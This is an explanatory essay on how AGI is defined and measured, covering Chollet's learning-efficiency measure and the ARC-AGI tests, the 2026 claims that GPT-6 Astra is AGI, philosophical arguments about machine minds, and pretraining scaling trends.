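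Suppose two programs learn the same new card game and end up winning equally often, the first after a few dozen games and the second after ten million. A test of skill would rate them equal. Give both a value and skill of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.2. Experience is larger for the slow learner, because information that it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. If experience is 0.3 for the first program and 4.8 for the second, their scores are

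0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1.

A third program might win just as often with no practice because an engineer had written the winning strategy into it. Its score would be close to zero, since it would have nothing left to generalise. Any useful knowledge a language model has gained from its training text counts as a prior when it is given a new task. Joscha Bach's complaint to Musser that current models need far too much training text is, in effect, about the denominator of this fraction.

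The definition captures something that tests of skill miss, but like Legg and Hutter's, it is uncomputable, because it measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet acknowledges that the choice of tasks and their values is subjective. He thinks the only sensible choice for now is the range of tasks that matter to people, and recommends comparing systems only if they have similar priors and reach the same level of skill.

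### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second from scratch.

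The test's design follows from the definition. Each task is new, to make memorised answers useless, and gives only a few examples, too few for ordinary statistical training. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the tasks rely only on what some psychologists think people know innately: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They contain no words or cultural symbols. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not settled what innate knowledge includes, that nobody had shown that a good score predicted anything outside the test, and that overlap between tasks might allow shortcuts.

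The worry about shortcuts was justified. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning, which raised the time a person needs for a typical task from 30 seconds to about five minutes. A year later *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organisation that now runs the tests, reported that models had probably been trained on puzzles like those in both versions, deliberately or not. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although its instructions had not mentioned the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it does not show how much they helped.

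A model may also produce a correct grid with only a shallow understanding of the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore goes back to ARC-AGI-1, where the best models now score near the maximum, and tests whether a model can apply the rule it has inferred to closely related cases.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can at most press a few keys, undo a move and select a cell. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

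The AI's score on each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and using fewer actions than the human earns only limited extra credit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. Frontier models scored below 1% at launch, but scores rose steeply within months.

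The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers kept only games that met this standard. The human figure for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so an average person would score well below 100%.

A more serious limitation is that the score covers only part of Chollet's fraction. It counts moves, but not how long a model reasons between them or how much its developers trained it beforehand. A company could still raise its score by training a model on many imitation games. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to limit this risk by keeping games private and excluding specially built harnesses from the official results. In an early trial, a harness designed by people who had seen a few public games raised one model's score on a variant of another game from 0% to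 97%, but the score stayed at zero on yet another game. The strategy evidently came from the people who built the harness. Hiding the games is a substitute for measuring priors, and it works only while the games remain unlike anything in the training data.

### Whether any intelligence is general

Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, assumes that one system can be good at learning many different things. A well-known objection is that no system can be good at learning everything. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across every possible problem.

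For example, a program might see the first two of three coin tosses and predict the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, any rule it follows, such as "repeat the last result" or "choose the opposite", will be right half the time. It can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and its assumptions match the more likely ones.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks at New York University, holds that human intelligence is specialised too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Chollet gives better examples. People are good at finding a short route through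 a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but not in four.

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis claims only that the human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and calls brains "extremely general" in that sense. Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that with the resources they have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

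Nobody in this exchange thinks that people can do every conceivable task, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people adapt remarkably well within the range evolution prepared them for. The dispute is over whether an intelligence must cover the whole space of possible tasks to be called "general".

That premise is too strong. Almost all possible tasks have no pattern and can be mastered only by memorising an endless list of arbitrary answers, so failing at them is hardly a blind spot. The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible task equal weight, which is why Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to a measure that gives simple environments more weight. Chollet likewise points out that the problems found in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. It is useful to call a person generally fit if they can swim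 the Channel and climb Everest, neither of which human bodies evolved to do, even though that person would die on Venus.

Hassabis's test, on the other hand, is too easy, because an old home computer with unlimited time and memory could also learn anything computable by trying every possible program in turn. Passing the test therefore can't be what makes people special. As Goldfeder and colleagues insist, what matters is how much a system can learn with realistic resources.

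Both sides therefore have to say which tasks count. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps the term AGI and limits it to systems that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Goldfeder and colleagues drop the term, but they want a system that could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and at other useful tasks, though they don't define "useful". Their goal is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI.

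It remains unclear how much a system loses at each task by covering many. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that spreading a fixed energy budget over more tasks leaves less for each. But tasks overlap, so they don't all need separate shares, which weakens the argument. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can also do harm. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who is more hopeful, told Musser that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as proof of what specialized systems can do. AlphaFold may well remain better at this than any general system, but a general system could be worse at it and still learn everything that a person can.

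## Whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, or more or less arrived. Both were talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Many test results exist for this model, so it is a good case for trying out the definitions of AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the GPT-6 Astra launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more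 of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but it had not turned out that way. For him the main question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and how it does so is a detail.

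Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations by Huang. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post did not mention that standard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That is a good reason to check his claim, but not to assume it is false.

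Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### What GPT-6 Astra scored

On 10 September the AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers had proposed. The main figures are below. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and, for ARC-AGI-3, from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

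| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | The same games | no figure | 99.9% |

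Astra gets a nearly perfect score on mathematics that almost nobody can do, but less than half marks on a test of office-type work. Its abilities therefore look uneven, though the two percentages are not directly comparable. OpenAI's table also compares Astra with other models rather than with people, so the first four rows cannot show whether it is better than a typical accountant.

ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, and Astra's two scores on it come from different harnesses. A model plays each game through a long series of separate requests. The standard harness passes on only the notes that the model has chosen to write down, so Astra repeatedly loses its train of thought and has to recover it from those notes. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the record when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's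 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapted harness is arguably the fairer comparison with them. OpenAI says its settings do not target this test, and any developer can use the same features. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms. The performance of the whole system seems more relevant to whether AGI exists, because most definitions do not require a model to work without ordinary software. But the whole system should then get the credit, since a harness built by Nvidia took another company's model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2%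 to completing every level.

Many reports, including The Next Web's, mistakenly compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. ARC Prize says it will report both results from now on, each labelled with its harness.

With the adapted harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It still does not call Astra AGI. The games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

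Around the same time, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer can check. The AGI Society notes that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems achieve together. This matters for any claim that a particular product is AGI.

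### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus had his own test ready. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without making anything up.
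2. Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer prize, with little or no human help.
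8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges decides. If AI completes eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

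Hardly any well-educated adult could pass this test, so Roytburg is wrong to present the list as a way of making the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues concrete. By Marcus and Brundage's count, four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most gifted people can do. Passing takes eight successes, so at least two must come from the last group. The consultancy Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, which seems fair. A pass would be impressive evidence for AGI, but because nearly everyone alive would fail, a fail is only weak evidence against it.

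Marcus reportedly thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria, although the source is a brief news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. Astra seems most likely to meet the tenth, given its work on the Navier–Stokes proof, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the fourth. The first three are better tests of ordinary competence and would be fairly easy to judge.

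### The argument that AGI came earlier

Some researchers think the September announcements were years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models performed competently on new tasks that nobody had trained them for. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

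In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing things. Marcus added that Shane Legg agreed that the essay lowered the bar. The complaint about arithmetic was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it is weaker against later ones. A general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, will carry out any calculation correctly, whereas the language models of 2023 could attempt almost anything that can be put into words but often got it wrong. Whether that counts as general intelligence depends on how well a system must perform, as well as on the range of tasks it can attempt.

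In a February comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the claim that AGI has arrived. They argue that critics demand more of machines than of people. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so a general intelligence need not either. It needs breadth, or ability in several fields, and depth, or strong performance within them. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, and in one study judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues think that models have passed the first two tiers, and that this is more than anyone asks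 of a person.

Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss tasks that involve controlling a body as an "anthropocentric bias". It is odd to call it a bias to include some human abilities when humans are the standard. The point is sound, but Chen and colleagues' argument still holds if their definition is restricted to tasks that need no body, as several other definitions are.

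Tim Maudlin makes the more fundamental objection that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he denies that a huge table of ready-made answers would be intelligent, however well it did on a typed test. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they are built like us, and we have no such knowledge about a machine. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should not rely on a glance after learning that the shop may stock convincing imitations. Maudlin is right, but a table of known answers cannot explain a result that nobody knew. Before Astra, the best proof showed that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart. According to OpenAI, Astra helped reduce this to 186. That result is hard to attribute to stored answers, though it does not show that Astra thinks as people do.

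Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answer Chen and colleagues with an experiment. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. This evidence is useful because it identifies a weakness that agreement on final answers would hide. But the models were older than Astra, so somebody would have to repeat the experiment with Astra. The article also plays down AI's proofs of open problems as quick recombination of known techniques on sometimes obscure questions. That description is less persuasive for Astra's work on prime numbers. According to OpenAI, Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, a part that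 had not changed for more than 80 years.

Two founders of the AGI community also told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach objects to how much text and computing power they need. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The comparison with his own abilities is a puzzling argument against AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can, only faster, would satisfy most definitions based on performance. His remark doesn't establish how much of his work Astra can do.

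Bach's complaint is more important, because Chen and colleagues reject it outright. They say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. This is true of chess, but somebody who needs ten years for every new skill will not acquire many, and "general" is supposed to cover the skills that a person or machine does not have yet. Chen and colleagues' reply therefore works only if general intelligence means what a system can do now, which Chollet and Bach deny.

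Astra's memory raises the same problem. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up and search its earlier sessions. Brockman thinks such note-taking has gone "unreasonably far" and that it doesn't matter whether a system learns this way. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the note-taking a workaround. A trial in which Astra had to learn an unfamiliar job alongside human trainees over several months would be more informative than either opinion.

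### One system, many definitions

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6 Astra. "Not measured" means that no published result settles the matter either way.

| Whose definition | What counts as AGI, or as the related term | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at tasks it was not trained for | Strong results in many fields | Met, like the models of 2023 |
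| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to one person's | Expert results in several fields | Met |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 1 | Equal to an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks | As above | Met |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Equal to the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | No agreed list of tasks | Not measured |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Scores on tasks, but not on whole jobs | Not measured |
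| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten mental abilities | No score (GPT-5 had 57%) | Not measured |
| Burnell and colleagues | No threshold, only a profile of ten faculties | No profile | Not measured |
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold, only a score | Nobody can calculate the score | Not measured |
| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on one kind of game | Not shown |
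| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | One or two, on Marcus's reported count | Not shown; no panel has judged |
| Bach | Learns better than people from far less reading | OpenAI's largest training run so far | Not met |
| Huang in March 2026 | Can create a $1 billion company | No known example | Not shown |
| Amodei ("powerful AI") | Smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields | Outstanding in mathematics, unclear elsewhere | Not measured |
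| Karnofsky ("transformative AI") | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution | No such change yet | Not met |

Interest rates offer a separate test for the last row. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that investors who expected explosive growth would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra hardly moved them. This is evidence about what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but only weak evidence about whether Astra is as capable as a person.

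Aguilera Briones found a similar pattern with evidence from 2024 and 2025. Existing systems qualified as AGI under only one of five families of definition, the one based on performance. They did not qualify under those based on capability levels, mental tests or learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones explains that the performance family is so easy to satisfy because it specifies neither the tasks nor the people for comparison, so whoever makes the claim can choose both. Huang and Brockman chose neither, which makes their statements even looser.

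The evidence has changed most for definitions based on learning. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, which were static grids. Within a year, Astra was playing unfamiliar games more efficiently than the median person who completed them. If similar results appeared for a wide range of real skills, the ARC Prize row would have to change. For most of the other rows, nobody has run the test. So "AGI has arrived" is true on the most permissive definitions, false on a few demanding ones, and unproven on those that most people would probably recognise as human-level intelligence.

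Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offers a comparison that counts against Altman's view that the term is empty. Passengers on a long drive to the San Francisco Bay Area may disagree near the end about whether they have arrived, because the region has no sharp edge. They still had a destination, and they could easily tell that they were far from it when they set out. The comparison fits the dispute over Morris and colleagues' levels very well. It fits less well when one definition measures performance and another measures learning, because then the passengers have different towns in mind. Even so, people who use different definitions can agree that AI is much closer to meeting all of them than it was in 2023.

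## Whether human-level machine intelligence can be built

AGI already exists by the loosest definitions. By stricter ones, it is still unclear whether any machine could match a human mind and, separately, whether the methods companies use now will produce one that does. Such a machine could be possible even if current methods fail, just as birds proved that something heavier than air can fly, but people who strapped wings to their arms still fell.

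### The argument from brain emulation

The best-known argument that human-level machines are possible starts from the fact that one physical object, the brain, already has human-level intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it out like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
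4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

A *machine* here is any complex system whose parts interact according to laws. To *emulate* the brain is to simulate its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce how people behave. *AI* means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and *before long* means within centuries. A disaster, such as a nuclear war, or a decision not to go ahead might prevent AI from being built, so the argument concludes only that it will arrive within centuries if nothing like this happens. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

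Chalmers argues from biology and physics that the brain is a machine. Every other organ appears to be one, and the brain seems to be no exception. If so, a computer that simulated the brain's smallest physical parts closely enough would behave as the brain does. If the simulation behaves like an intelligent person, it is AI by definition. Random noise in the brain is no obstacle, because the simulation only has to behave as some person might, not predict what a particular person will say next.

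The argument is weakest on timing. Simulating every molecule in a cup of tea is far beyond any existing computer, so a practical brain emulation would have to work at a coarser level, perhaps that of neurons and their connections. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation can leave out before its behaviour changes. Chalmers relies on steady progress in science and technology, which is a fairly safe assumption over centuries rather than decades.

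Chalmers also argues that since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Evolution is good evidence that human-level intelligence is possible, but weak evidence of how hard it is to make, because intelligent life may have needed an enormous amount of luck. We can't infer how much from our own existence, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question.

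OpenAI and Anthropic are not copying brains, so neither argument describes what these companies do. Chalmers thought machine learning might also succeed, but he doubted that anyone would write a human-level program by hand. He acknowledged that every route had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

### Gödel, tacit skill and the Chinese room

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the mind is not a machine, using a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and rules F that is rich enough for arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that means, in effect, "F cannot prove this sentence". F cannot prove G, because it would then contradict itself, so G is true. Lucas reasoned that every computer is equivalent to some such F, and that a human mathematician can see that G is true although the computer cannot prove it.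 Since this applies to every computer, he concluded that the mathematician is not a computer.

The usual reply is that the mathematician sees only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. Nobody could tell by inspection whether a system complicated enough to describe a whole human mind was consistent, and most people hold inconsistent beliefs.

The physicist Roger Penrose used a similar argument against the second premise. He concluded that no computation can reproduce human thought, and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can follow. Chalmers replies that such a brain would still be a mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a device that used the same processes. If Penrose is right, AGI is still possible, but it would need different hardware from that in today's data centres. The evidence that the brain works this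 way is also thin. Computers have now helped to prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for more than a century, which doesn't refute Penrose's logic but weakens the case that mathematical insight is beyond them.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, attacked the same premise in 1972 by arguing that human skill is largely tacit. An experienced driver doesn't consult rules about when to change gear, and a nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Dreyfus inferred that no program made of explicit rules could match such skill. He was largely right about the programs of his time, whose authors were trying to write down the rules. But, as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work through networks of simple units that contain no explicit rules. People can build such networks too. Today's language models are an example, since nobody wrote out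 their grammar for them. The part of Dreyfus's case that survives is his view that much human skill depends on having a body.

John Searle objected to the third premise. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an enormous rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the answers the book prescribes and passes them back. They are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded in 1980 that a computer running a program could likewise give all the right answers without understanding anything. Ned Block made a related argument in 1981 that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

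The Chinese room doesn't limit what a machine can do, because Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. He also believes that a machine with the brain's internal computational structure would have a mind, but his argument doesn't depend on this. A machine that kept perfect accounts without understanding them would still replace accountants. Searle's objection has little bearing on whether someone can build such a machine, though it matters a great deal to whether the machine would have experiences.

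Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that the mind is not physical and acts on the brain from outside. If so, simulating the brain's physical parts would leave out something essential. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could copy, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. For anyone who doubts this strong kind of dualism, human-level machines are very probably possible.

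### A proof that learning from people is intractable

A human-level machine might be possible in principle but impossible to build by training a program on examples of human behaviour, which is a large part of how companies are trying to build one. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that this method cannot work. They argue that the task is *intractable*, meaning that the computing it needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

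They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a new situation, B is the set of all possible responses, B_s is the set of suitable ones, and ε is a small margin. If two of ten possible responses are suitable, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible. Because the standard is so low, a proof that nobody can meet it would be very powerful.

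The proof shows that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that theorists believe has no fast solution.

1. In that problem, someone supplies examples that each consist of a string of bits and a label, 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
2. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method. Give it these examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
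3. If a perfect program exists, her method has a fair chance of finding one that beats the coin. If none exists, it cannot find one.
4. Try out whatever program it returns on fresh examples, repeating the whole procedure if necessary. The results reveal which case holds.
5. That would be a fast solution to the hard problem, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

The mistake is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D begins as a source of human behaviour but becomes any source whose examples an efficient program could generate. Those examples could include labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern. People don't behave like hash functions; their chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Dr Ingenia's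 method only has to work on human behaviour, so it doesn't matter if it fails on hash functions.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that machines have already learned. If one replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step of the argument still applies, and learning to recognise the pictures should be intractable. Neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

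One might try to rescue the proof by finding some human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Without the key, no program could predict the result, however much data it had, and neither could a person. Guerzhoy says that a repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part is interesting in its own right. It would also have to account for the built-in assumptions that make some learning programs much better than others at a particular kind of problem.

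Guerzhoy's reply seems to refute the proof, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Language models predict human writing far better than chance, which is some evidence that much of human behaviour is learnable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations get longer, but it makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is as patternless as the proof requires.

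### Scaling

No theorem settles whether present methods are enough to build human-level machine intelligence, so the evidence has to come from what they have achieved. The central method is *scaling*, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Developers have found that models improve in a fairly regular way as they are scaled.

Training a language model has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. This can reward other skills, since the next line of a calculation is easier to predict if one can do the calculation. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries to solve problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques mainly make use of the intelligence that comes from pretraining.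 His article includes figures that companies usually keep secret.

The figures are for *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI expresses it as log-perplexity, and lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options. The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

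| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look tiny, but a model makes a prediction at every step of a long text, so small improvements add up.

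METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The usual scaling laws predict diminishing returns, with each further improvement needing a larger increase in computing, so steady growth in computing would not explain the acceleration.

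The acceleration may just be OpenAI catching up after a long delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Pachocki's figures fit this well. The fall of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accounts for nearly all the progress before 2026, so the slow trend is mostly an average of one early drop and a long standstill. Part of the acceleration may also be an artefact. The test data is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

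If gw is right, the recent rate is unlikely to last. But the explanation also implies that pretraining had stalled for reasons specific to one company and could still produce substantial gains. That potential matters more for whether present methods can go further, while the exact rate matters more for predicting dates.

Pretraining loss captures only part of a model's capability because reinforcement learning does not affect it, as Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress on an index of overall capability roughly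 doubled in speed in the second half of that year, when reasoning models such as o3 arrived. OpenAI's pretraining was not advancing at the time.

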